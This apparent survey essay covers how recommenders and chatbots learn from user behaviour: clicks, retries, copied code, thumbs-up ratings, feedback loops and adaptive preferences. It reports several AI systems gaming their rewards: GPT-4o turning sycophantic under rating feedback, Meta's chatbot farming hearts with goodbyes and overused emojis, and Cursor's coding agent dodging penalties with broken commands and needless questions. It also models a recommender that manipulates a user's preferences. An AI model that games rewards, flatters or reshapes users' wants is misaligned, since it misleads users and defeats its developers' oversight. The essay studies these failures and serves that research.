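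Under the model's assumptions, a minority user who watches honestly has a 26% chance of finishing at least one mainstream video and a 74% chance of watching no niche video. Multiplying these gives a 19.2% chance that the platform puts her in the wrong group and recommends majority videos, none of which she likes. Her expected loss is 0.192 × 1.8, or about 0.35. She loses only 0.30 by skipping every mainstream video, so she skips them. Majority users don't face this problem, because watching mainstream videos puts them in the right group.

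If all minority users watched whatever they liked, the platform would learn that both groups like mainstream videos and could safely recommend them to anyone whose group it couldn't identify. Each minority user would then keep the 0.30 and still get 1.8 later. But while the others skip mainstream videos, no minority user gains by being the first to stop skipping them. The platform therefore wrongly infers that minority users have no interest in mainstream videos, though they like 90% of them.

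The result depends on the platform having little information when it decides. If the trial were ten times as long, a minority user would lose 3 by skipping mainstream videos and gain less than 0.1. Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch niche videos they don't like, but doing so would gain them nothing in this example, because skipping mainstream videos is enough to put them in the right group. Some TikTok users in the survey reported watching videos they didn't care for to get more of the same type. However, the survey didn't compare minority and majority users, so the unequal burden remains a theoretical prediction.

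Majority users can also steer an algorithm on the minority's behalf. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that picks up only the strongest patterns in its data, so it offers minority users popular items when they would prefer niche ones. If enough majority users deliberately engage with niche items, the recommender picks up the minority's tastes too and gives them better recommendations. A reward model trained on the same log would wrongly predict that the majority users who helped also like niche items.

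### Reading actions as messages

Users who act strategically are often trying to communicate, and a learner that treated their actions as messages might learn more from them than from naive clicks. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) models a person and a robot working towards a goal that only the person knows. The person chooses actions partly to inform the robot, because a well-informed robot is more helpful, and the robot takes this into account when it interprets the actions.

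Users who act to steer an algorithm can reveal goals that naive behaviour can't. If two actions suit a person equally well at the moment, a robot that reads them literally can't use the person's choice to tell one goal from another. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a person who anticipates the robot's response may have a reason to choose one action as a signal. Under certain conditions, a robot that expects such signals can identify the goal from a single action.

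A system that assumes people are signalling to it can misread those who aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just crossing the park is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just crossing lowers that probability to one third. A robot that assumes the person is teaching lowers it to zero, and may therefore be certain of something false if the person was just crossing.

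Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less harmful than the opposite one, provided person and robot want the same outcome. Write U(person, robot) for how well the pair does:

U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, expects teaching)

The first step holds because people who teach a literal robot do at least as well as they would without teaching. The second holds because literal reading is by definition the best response to literal behaviour. So reading a teacher literally is safer than reading an ordinary person as a teacher.

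One study used data from 60 people who had moved through simple grid maps, some just to score points and others to show a learner which tiles were safe. A robot that took the moves literally, as attempts to score points, inferred the rules at least as accurately as one that assumed people were teaching, even when they were. One reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70% of the people who were trying to teach better than the literal model did. That explains only part of the gap in accuracy, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

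The case for taking behaviour literally is weaker for a recommender. If someone skips a favourite song, a literal reading of the skip is false. Milli and Dragan's proof covers how well a human and robot perform together, not whether what the robot learns about the human will stay accurate under a different algorithm. But treating every skip as a message would require knowing what each user believes about the algorithm, or learning from data how each user signals. Some users also don't want the algorithm to learn what they like. One participant in the music-player study described clicking "like" on YouTube videos they disliked, and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, so that the site couldn't pigeonhole them.

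## Behavioural signals from chatbots and coding assistants

Chatbot users can say what they want, for example by asking for a shorter answer, whereas people who use a recommender have to hint at it by skipping and liking. But most chatbot users don't comment on answers. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.9% contained any feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". To learn from the rest, a developer has to interpret what users did, such as whether they wrote back, asked again, copied the answer or kept the code.

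Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot's answer falls short. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding, research and creative writing, and five mostly asked simpler questions. The interviews are unusually direct evidence of accommodation because people explained why they settled for an answer. But the 11 experienced users came from large technology companies and universities, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is.

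### Continuing the conversation

When people keep replying to a chatbot they use for company, it is reasonable to guess at first that they enjoy the conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions with Chai, a social chatbot app. They then used its scores to discard the chatbot's weaker draft replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The rise in retention is better evidence of enjoyment than the rise in conversation length, though people also return to apps they would rather not use, as many TikTok users do.

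When people use a chatbot to get something done, a long conversation may be a bad sign. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind users of Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes photos and answers questions about them. Over ten days, they shared 363 conversations from their daily lives. In 38, the user wrote nothing after the first description, nearly always because it had already met their goal. In 24 much longer conversations, with a median of 10.5 rounds, people struggled to get a usable answer and often failed. One woman needed ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her fridge. A learner that treats every further message as a sign of satisfaction would score the 24 long conversations highest and the 38 short ones lowest.

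It is also hard to tell from a conversation's length whether the user finished or gave up. The researchers grouped 286 conversations as short and successful, with a median of two rounds, and 53 as unsuccessful, with a median of three.

### Asking again

A user who sends the same request twice was probably unhappy with the first answer, so a retry is a fairly good negative signal. But it reveals little about what was wrong. Eight of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said they often just repeat or rephrase a request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Several found it hard to say what they disliked about an answer.

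People also stop retrying when they no longer expect it to work. One interviewee said that if a task has taken seven prompts in the past, "I probably won't even try anymore". This is accommodation by someone who doesn't believe the better option is possible. Fewer retries may therefore mean that a company's answers have improved, or that its users have stopped making difficult requests. Some users retry with a different chatbot, so the retry appears only in a competitor's log.

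Rephrasing a request is more informative than repeating it, because the changes may reveal what the first answer lacked. But people also reduce their requests to what they think the model can do. Suppose someone asks for a literature review, finds invented references in it, and asks for a list of search terms instead. The log contains a failed request followed by a successful one, and a reward model could learn that this user likes lists of search terms. Five interviewees described a milder version, where they break a task into small steps and guide the chatbot through them. They may not like working this way, but it gets them a usable result.

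### Copying an answer and keeping code

Copying an answer suggests that the user found it good enough to use, but it can easily be a false positive if the user had no time to check the answer or only glanced at it. One interviewee admitted to copying and pasting without much thought when short of time. Another looks only at the overall structure of an answer, which they call "a gut check".

Others notice the flaws and accept the answer anyway. One interviewee found fixing the answer faster than more prompting: "I accept a sub-optimal reply and fix it manually." Five others described doing the same. They weren't talking specifically about code, but the reasoning also applies to programmers.

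Suppose a coding assistant writes a function with a bug that a programmer could fix in four minutes. Asking again and checking the result would take her two minutes, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the new version will work. If it doesn't, she will have to spend the four minutes anyway. Asking again would therefore take her an average of 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.8 minutes, so she keeps the flawed code. If she thought the chance was 60%, asking again would take 3.6 minutes, and she would ask. In general, if a fix takes F minutes, another request takes R minutes and the chance of success is p, she keeps the flawed code whenever:

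pF < R

Whether a user accepts flawed code depends on how hard it is to repair and how much she expects from a second attempt. Users will therefore accept flawed code more often from an assistant that rarely corrects its mistakes than from an equally flawed one that responds well to complaints.

What a programmer does with suggested code after accepting it is a better guide to what she wants than the acceptance itself. If she deletes a function a minute later, a system that counts only acceptances will still record a success, while one that checks whether the code survives won't. If she edits it, the changes show what she thought worth repairing. Both signals can still mislead, because code can also survive when nobody has noticed a bug, or when so much else depends on it that replacing it would be too much trouble.

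### Saying that an answer helped

A thumbs up is explicit feedback, but it can mislead for some of the same reasons. In the first part of the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, participants practised telling Be My AI whether its replies were helpful while using it to locate a door. Eight of the 11 said "helpful" or "great", although some hadn't found the description helpful enough. One called it helpful without having found the door from the app's replies. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing, which would be politeness rather than accommodation. In everyday use, a few participants also trusted wrong answers about things they couldn't easily check, such as the layout of a microwave's control panel.

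A lack of feedback is just as hard to interpret. Four of the five less experienced users Sharma and colleagues interviewed didn't know they could give a chatbot feedback. If a system treats the lack of a thumbs down as approval, it will count these people as satisfied whatever they think.

Blind users of Be My AI, an app that describes photos, had much the same problem with long answers as the chatbot user who wanted two sentences. The app had no length setting, and users couldn't ask a question until it had described their photo. In the everyday conversations, users wrote a median of 10 words and the app replied with a median of 160. Six of the 11 participants considered it a serious limitation that they couldn't ask first. One of them, who was looking for her keys, received "a bunch of information that I did not want". A log of these conversations would show people repeatedly using an app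 that gives long descriptions, but it wouldn't show that many of them wanted shorter ones.

The researchers had taught the participants to ask for "less detail", and about half did so at home. One woman welcomed the idea in the lab because the app gave her too much information, but she never asked for less detail during the ten days. She said that doing so didn't come naturally and that she had forgotten about it. Telling people once about a better option may not be enough to make it one of the options they consider.

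### Habits that form within a few sessions

Users also adapt to a chatbot by settling into a fixed way of asking. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users of a free website that offered GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. In the first message of each session, they separated what the user wanted, such as a Python program, from how they phrased it, such as "please" or "can you". They then used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, to measure how much a user's messages differed from one another.

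For long-term users, who had at least ten sessions over 15 days or more, the average number of different requests and phrasings after i sessions closely followed two formulas:

kinds of request ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 sessions, a typical long-term user had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Users did most of their experimenting in the first three to five sessions. They didn't converge on the same style, so there is no sign that they were all discovering a single best way to ask.

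People tended to keep using words from their first five sessions. Zhu and colleagues tracked 13 words and phrases, and each appeared 5.7 to 49.4 times as often in the later sessions of people who had used it early as in those of people who had not. For "please", the rates were 29% and 2.5%.

Early use of a word may predict later use because of a person's existing traits, rather than because early experiments create lasting habits. A polite person, for example, will write "please" in the second session and in the fortieth. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each user a baseline tendency to use a word, and early use still predicted later use. But the model assumes that this baseline is unrelated to early use, while polite people are the most likely to write "please" early. The study is observational, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't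 establish causes.

Switching models seems to disrupt these habits. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first messages to GPT-4 differed far more from their last messages to GPT-3.5 than those last messages had differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. However, users chose when to switch, and some may have brought new kinds of tasks to GPT-4 or moved straight from one fixed habit to another.

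The logs don't measure satisfaction, so a settled habit may mean that the user has found what works or has stopped looking. Zhu and colleagues describe, for example, a user who gets a mediocre summary from a vague request and concludes that the AI can do no better. They also found that people who varied their phrasing more in the first few sessions went on using the site for longer. Variety may have helped them get better answers, or keen users may both experiment more and stay longer. Long-term users were a quarter of the people in the study but supplied 42% of the sessions, so a reward model trained on such logs would learn disproportionately from them.

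### Four systems trained on users' behaviour

Several companies have described what happened when they trained on signals like these. The best documented cases come from OpenAI (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025), two teams at Meta (Han and colleagues; Nie, Guan and colleagues in *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) and Cursor.

| System | Signal | Reported gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
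| ChatGPT update of April 2025 (OpenAI) | Thumbs up and down, added to other rewards | Test users seemed to like it | Flattery, and support for users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans |
| Meta AI, strongest version tested (Han and colleagues) | Heart reactions | 28% more hearts | Helpfulness score down 16%, more goodbyes, fewer questions |
| Meta's AI characters (Nie and colleagues) | Predicted replies and thumbs up, used to select training examples | Up to 19.4% more engagement per active user, from the whole process | One version overused emojis and lost engagement |
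| Composer, a coding agent (Cursor) | Users' responses to its work | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | Broken commands and needless questions |

All these gains are in users' behaviour or immediate reactions. None of the four accounts reports a test of whether users would have preferred an option they didn't have, so we can't tell from them how much accommodation contributed to the gains. The side effects mostly have causes other than accommodation.

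### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version's responses were so agreeable that they encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

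User feedback also helped the update pass its final test. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, which suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data were positive. A test that relies on the same signal as the training can't reveal a fault in that signal. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

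The users who gave a thumbs up to flattery probably enjoyed it at the time, which makes this closer to impulse than to accommodation. But some people put up with flattery they don't enjoy. Four of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees were uneasy that ChatGPT agrees with them too readily, and one said it "just tells me what I want to hear". Zhu and colleagues note that other users felt they had lost a companion when OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. The company can't tell from a thumbs up alone which kind of user gave it.

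### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's chatbot on live users, with at least a million messages each. The versions differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Compared with the version trained without hearts, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness, while the 0.3 version received 28% more hearts and scored 16% lower. Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

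Manual checks showed that the chatbot had become more cheerful and had started to say goodbye without being prompted. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% in the middle version and 2.8% in the strongest. The strongest version sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated farewells. Both the middle and strongest versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

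The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. If messages with "bye" still received hearts at twice the average rate, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the other 26 percentage points probably came from the more cheerful tone, as the researchers suspect. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be what people want. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

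The reward model learned very accurately which replies would get hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts from real users. The mistake was to treat a heart as a rating of the reply alone, when users often gave one to rate the whole conversation or to say goodbye.

### Predicted replies in Meta's social chatbots

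Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested each of the eight versions built after the public launch for a week against the model already in use, and seven increased engagement. They measured breadth, which is how often an average user engaged with the characters during the week, and depth, which is the total engagement of an average user who engaged at all. The largest increases from a single version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

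User signals contributed only a small part of the gains. The main reward came from paid annotators, who chatted with the characters or read past conversations and picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. The chatbot wrote several replies to a real message, and the team kept the best one if it scored highly enough. New features also contributed to the gains. For example, letting characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7%.

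The team decided against using the predictions as a direct reward because it had found several biases in them:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours wordy answers over questions.
- They often give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different share of positive reactions from others, such as requests for images. The model can raise its accuracy by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
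- The model puts too much weight on how happy the user already seemed before the latest reply.

All four biases concern when and where people react. Accommodation is a separate problem that would remain even if the team corrected all four. For example, if a user writes back because a character's reply missed the point, that reply would still count as a success.

The twelfth version shows how optimising too hard against a reward model can backfire. On messages from users, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. Yet depth fell by 2.9%, breadth hardly changed, and the new version began to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, since it may mean the chatbot has learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

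Removing a bias from the reward model may not remove it from the chatbot. In one experiment, researchers deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in each conversation. A style that users once tolerated could persist in the same way.

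### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor can release a retrained version of Composer about every five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training. This reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The improvements in the table are small but encouraging, because Cursor measured whether code stayed in the project as well as whether the programmer accepted it. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. If shorter waits make it easier to ask again, programmers had less reason to settle for flawed code, yet they kept more of the agent's code. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is weaker evidence, since people also stop complaining when they give up on a request.

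The agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to a summary of Cursor's post by daily.dev, a news site for programmers. An agent can't receive a penalty for a bad edit it hasn't made. Training on hearts, by contrast, made Meta's chatbot ask fewer questions. In both cases the number of questions changed because of how the company calculated the reward, not because users had shown how many questions they wanted.

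### How much the signals can teach

It is less clear whether user feedback makes a model better at its work as well as more popular. Liu and colleagues tested this on two large collections of chatbot conversations. They compared two methods, one in which the model learned only whether a user was pleased and another in which it learned what the user had asked for, such as a clarification. The extra detail improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. This result is less encouraging than the Qwen Team's view that users are good judges of coding agents. The two are compatible if users recognise a good result but seldom explain what a bad one lacks.

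Feedback is poor partly because it takes effort to give. In a second study, Sharma and colleagues asked 20 people to write one document with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, their own version of the interface. It let users highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or have the chatbot help them decide what to change. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of feedback messages gave specific instructions, up from 66% with ChatGPT, and 58% referred to the user's goal, up from 32%. The chatbot made mistakes at similar rates in both versions, so the difference probably came from the interface.

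These people evidently had more specific wishes than they expressed in an ordinary chat window. But the new interface didn't make their feedback significantly clearer, and they were no happier with the finished documents. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

Signals that require no effort from the user, such as the mouse and eye movements that Chang and colleagues recorded, would avoid this burden. But paid workers in an experiment may read more carefully than someone in a hurry, so these signals could be less informative in everyday use.

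Random disagreement between people seems to be a smaller obstacle. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a single randomly chosen verdict for each pair. On test pairs where the annotators were unanimous, both models picked the preferred reply about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without this training. Using the noisier verdicts did not measurably reduce accuracy, as one would expect if random errors cancel out.

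A bigger problem is that what a reward model learns soon goes out of date. When Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024, it predicted annotators' choices in later live chats only 50 to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on data up to the end of December was right 67% of the time on the newest batch. In a separate test on users, training the chatbot on messages sent to its latest version increased depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with training it on messages sent to earlier versions. Developers therefore have good reason to keep collecting new data, but those data come from people who have already adapted to the latest version.

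## Retraining on adapted behaviour and preferences that adapt

Each time a company retrains a chatbot on users' behaviour, it changes the answers users see, and their reactions to those answers become the data for the following version. If people accepted a second-best answer in the first round, the next version may offer it more often and the better answer less often. The next log will then seem to contain stronger evidence that people like the second-best answer, even if their tastes haven't changed.

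### Four rounds of retraining

Suppose users value a short answer at 2, a medium one at 1 and leaving at 0. The chatbot gives one answer to each request, and the user either copies it or leaves. By the Boltzmann formula, users copy short answers 88% of the time and medium ones 73%. In the chatbot's first version, 30% of answers are short and the rest are medium.

The company's reward model scores each length by its share of all copied answers, without adjusting for how often the chatbot offered it. Each new version of the chatbot then offers the two lengths in proportion to the squares of their scores. The squaring is a simple stand-in for training that strongly favours high-scoring outputs.

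| Version | Short answers offered | Answers copied per 100 requests | Medium answers' share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 78 | 66% |
| 2 | 21% | 76 | 76% |
| 3 | 9% | 75 | 89% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 73 | 98% |

To an engineer reading these logs in order, the evidence for medium answers would seem to grow stronger with each version. Yet in every round, users copied 88% of the short answers they received. The only warning is the small drop in copied answers, which could have many other causes.

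The loop doesn't always favour the second-best option. If more than about 41% of the first version's answers had been short, the same rule would have produced a chatbot that gave almost only short answers. If each version instead offered each length in proportion to its score, the share of short answers would rise slowly, from 30% to 34% and then 38%, because users copy them more often. In this example, the worse option wins because the better one starts out rare and the training exaggerates differences in score.

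*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025)) proves a related result about beliefs.

 

When people and an AI learn from each other's statements, a false belief can become permanent if each round of learning amplifies it. With 101 participants, this requires only that people and the AI discount each other's reported beliefs by a factor of less than ten. Other forces work against this, and how they interact with the feedback loop is an open question.

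### Simulated users

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item, based on how much they expected to like it and how high the system ranked it. A user would choose the second item over the top one only if it was about 1.7 times as appealing, so users often settled for a highly ranked item when a better one was further down.

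When the researchers trained the recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, and then the effect faded. When they retrained it in every round, choices kept growing more alike, without a matching increase in how much users liked what they got. Users whose choices had become most like a similar user's tended to benefit least. This doesn't prove that the similarity caused the loss, since a system that misjudges someone with unusual tastes could cause both.

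In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) measured how far a large commercial recommender pushes users with no preferences, by simulating users who picked at random from its suggestions. Each user started with a random item, and the first item they picked from the suggestions was on average 33.5 percentile points more popular. After that, popularity drifted slightly down on average, though it rose for 41% of users, and after 50 steps the average was at the 83rd percentile. Anyone who read a log of these random choices as preferences would conclude that the users like popular items. Even simulated users with a strong aversion to popular items ended up with items of middling popularity. The system didn't retrain during a run, so the study measures the bias that would enter the next log, but not how retraining would affect that bias.

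In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) did include retraining. They simulated two years of monthly updates, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. With all eight recommenders they tested, each user's consumption became concentrated on fewer items over time. But this also happened when users never followed a recommendation, so the recommenders can't be the whole cause. The simulation itself probably contributed, because 40% of the items users considered on their own were ones they had already chosen often.

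The difference between never and always following recommendations is better evidence of the recommenders' influence. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases was 0.71 when users never followed recommendations and 0.95 when they always did. The coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few take nearly all sales. However, individual users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption at the end.

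What people see can also change their tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interest in an item can grow when they click on it and shrink when they pass it over. The simulated system had 100 items and showed five at a time. Every recommender except a random one soon settled on the five items whose appeal grew most with use. A recommender with perfect knowledge of users' current interests narrowed those interests faster than recommenders that had to learn them. These results depend on interest reinforcing itself. If people grow bored with what they see often, their interest can settle at a stable level.

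### Evidence from real users

Field studies of recommenders have had conflicting results on how recommendations affect the variety of what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations broadened what individuals consumed while concentrating overall demand on fewer items. They also cite studies in which recommendations narrowed individuals' choices or reduced the variety of music people listened to.

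*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an intervention on a platform had a small effect on later recommendations. It increased the share of celebrity content in some users' feeds by up to 1.71% in relative terms, which would take a feed from 10% celebrity content to about 10.2%. The effect was largest for people who had seen a moderate amount of such content, and close to zero for those who already saw the most. Small changes could add up over many rounds of retraining, but they could also fade, as they did in Chaney and colleagues' simulation of a single training.

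For chatbots, the closest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more sycophantic when the human judgements are flawed. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models and concluded that most of it comes from earlier stages, when models learn from general text and example answers.

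*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps reconcile these findings by separating two behaviours. Models already deferred to a claim in the user's prompt before any training on instructions or preferences. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that point but appeared in every model that had received later training. So when a chatbot is too agreeable, users' feedback may not be the cause, and removing that feedback may not fix it.

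### What would stop the loop

In the four-round example, the company could stop the loop by dividing the number of times users copied each kind of answer by the number of times the chatbot offered it. This would show that users copy short answers more often. But it works only while the chatbot still offers enough short answers to measure this rate, and version 4 gives them in only about 15 of every thousand requests. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that reweighting the data made users better off and their choices less alike.

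A company can also keep showing items that its model doesn't expect to do best, which engineers call exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes it as the key to breaking feedback loops. In live experiments on a short-video platform, exploration increased the range of videos in circulation, which the researchers linked to higher long-term engagement. Engagement is an imperfect measure of what people want, but a wider range of videos gives them a chance to show that they want something else.

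Jiang and colleagues recommend constant random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items. But when they added a little randomness to the recommender with perfect knowledge, interests narrowed faster, because the system came across more items whose appeal grows with use. Exploration is also limited to items that exist. If the chatbot can't write short answers, users can't choose them until someone builds that ability.

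### When people come to like what they have

A user who wanted short answers may no longer want them after a year of medium-length ones. This is an adaptive preference, meaning the preference itself has changed to fit the available options. A reward model that scores medium-length answers above short ones would then match the user's current preference, and no statistical correction would find an error.

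Preferences can shift after very little exposure. In an experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of participants who would turn to an AI about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those who had discussed such issues with one, but hardly changed among those who had talked to one about something else. According to the paper's full title, preferences shifted even when people hadn't chosen AI support. Some may have lowered their expectations, while others may have discovered that they liked it, but the percentages don't show which explains the shift.

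The philosopher Jon Elster thought this distinction crucial. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster objects to how such a preference forms, because it changes without the person noticing or choosing it. Deliberately training yourself to want less is different, and so is learning from experience. Someone who has tried both lengths and come to prefer medium answers will probably still prefer them when short ones are available, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if they came within reach. For Elster, a company couldn't justify the lack of short answers by pointing to the user's contentment if the lack had caused that contentment.

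The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people in severe deprivation may learn to expect little and so report being satisfied. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a poor part of India who didn't protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them to see it as a problem. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing, and that we should look at what they are really able to do and be. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies this idea to AI by considering whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. A reward model trained on clicks measures none of these things, even if it predicts satisfaction perfectly.

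Sen argued in the 1970s that actions alone can't reveal preferences, and that we need "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes the same criticism of recommender systems that rely on behaviour.

Serene Khader, another philosopher, warns against treating people with adapted preferences as if they could no longer judge for themselves. A woman who puts up with unfair treatment at home may be making a sensible trade-off if leaving would cost her her income and her place in the community. Khader doesn't think every adapted preference is good for the person who has it, but she argues that outsiders should work with people to improve their conditions, not overrule them. On this view, the reward model's score is a fair record of a choice made under poor conditions, and the remedy is to improve the conditions. A company that switched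 everyone to short answers in the name of their "true" preferences would be making the mistake Khader describes. (An unwanted paragraph is of course a trivial hardship compared with the ones these philosophers had in mind.)

### Which moment's preferences should count

If preferences change, a system's designers have to decide which ones it should satisfy. The decision is harder when the system can cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

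In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting these changes before a company deploys a recommender. They train a model on past interactions to forecast how users' preferences would develop under the new system. They compare this forecast with "natural" shifts, meaning how preferences would develop if recommendations were random. They then penalise a system if its items appeal to people much more after its influence than they would have otherwise. In simulations, a recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that didn't plan ahead, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

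This method could detect a recommender that manipulates people, but it would miss a shortage of options that affects everyone, because random recommendations can come only from existing items. If none of the available answers are short, users will get used to longer ones under the random baseline too, and the penalty will be close to zero.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) directly study the choice between earlier and later preferences. Standard models use one fixed reward function, R, to evaluate every action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their model, the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

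In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he will come to want them if a system shows them to him. The first one costs the system 100 points by Bob's original preferences, and each later one earns 100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gains overall from the third one onwards, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system, and each has a cost:

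| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
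| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which version that is |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

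Relying on initial preferences can go wrong, even though it gives the system no direct incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. Earlier influence may also have shaped the initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company trains its reward model, the system will act to keep him one. Retraining may not help, because Bob will say again that he wants conspiracy theories.

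Stopping the system from planning ahead helps only partly. It leaves the system less time to change people, but it also keeps the system from accounting for the long-term harm of tricks such as clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the user's trust.

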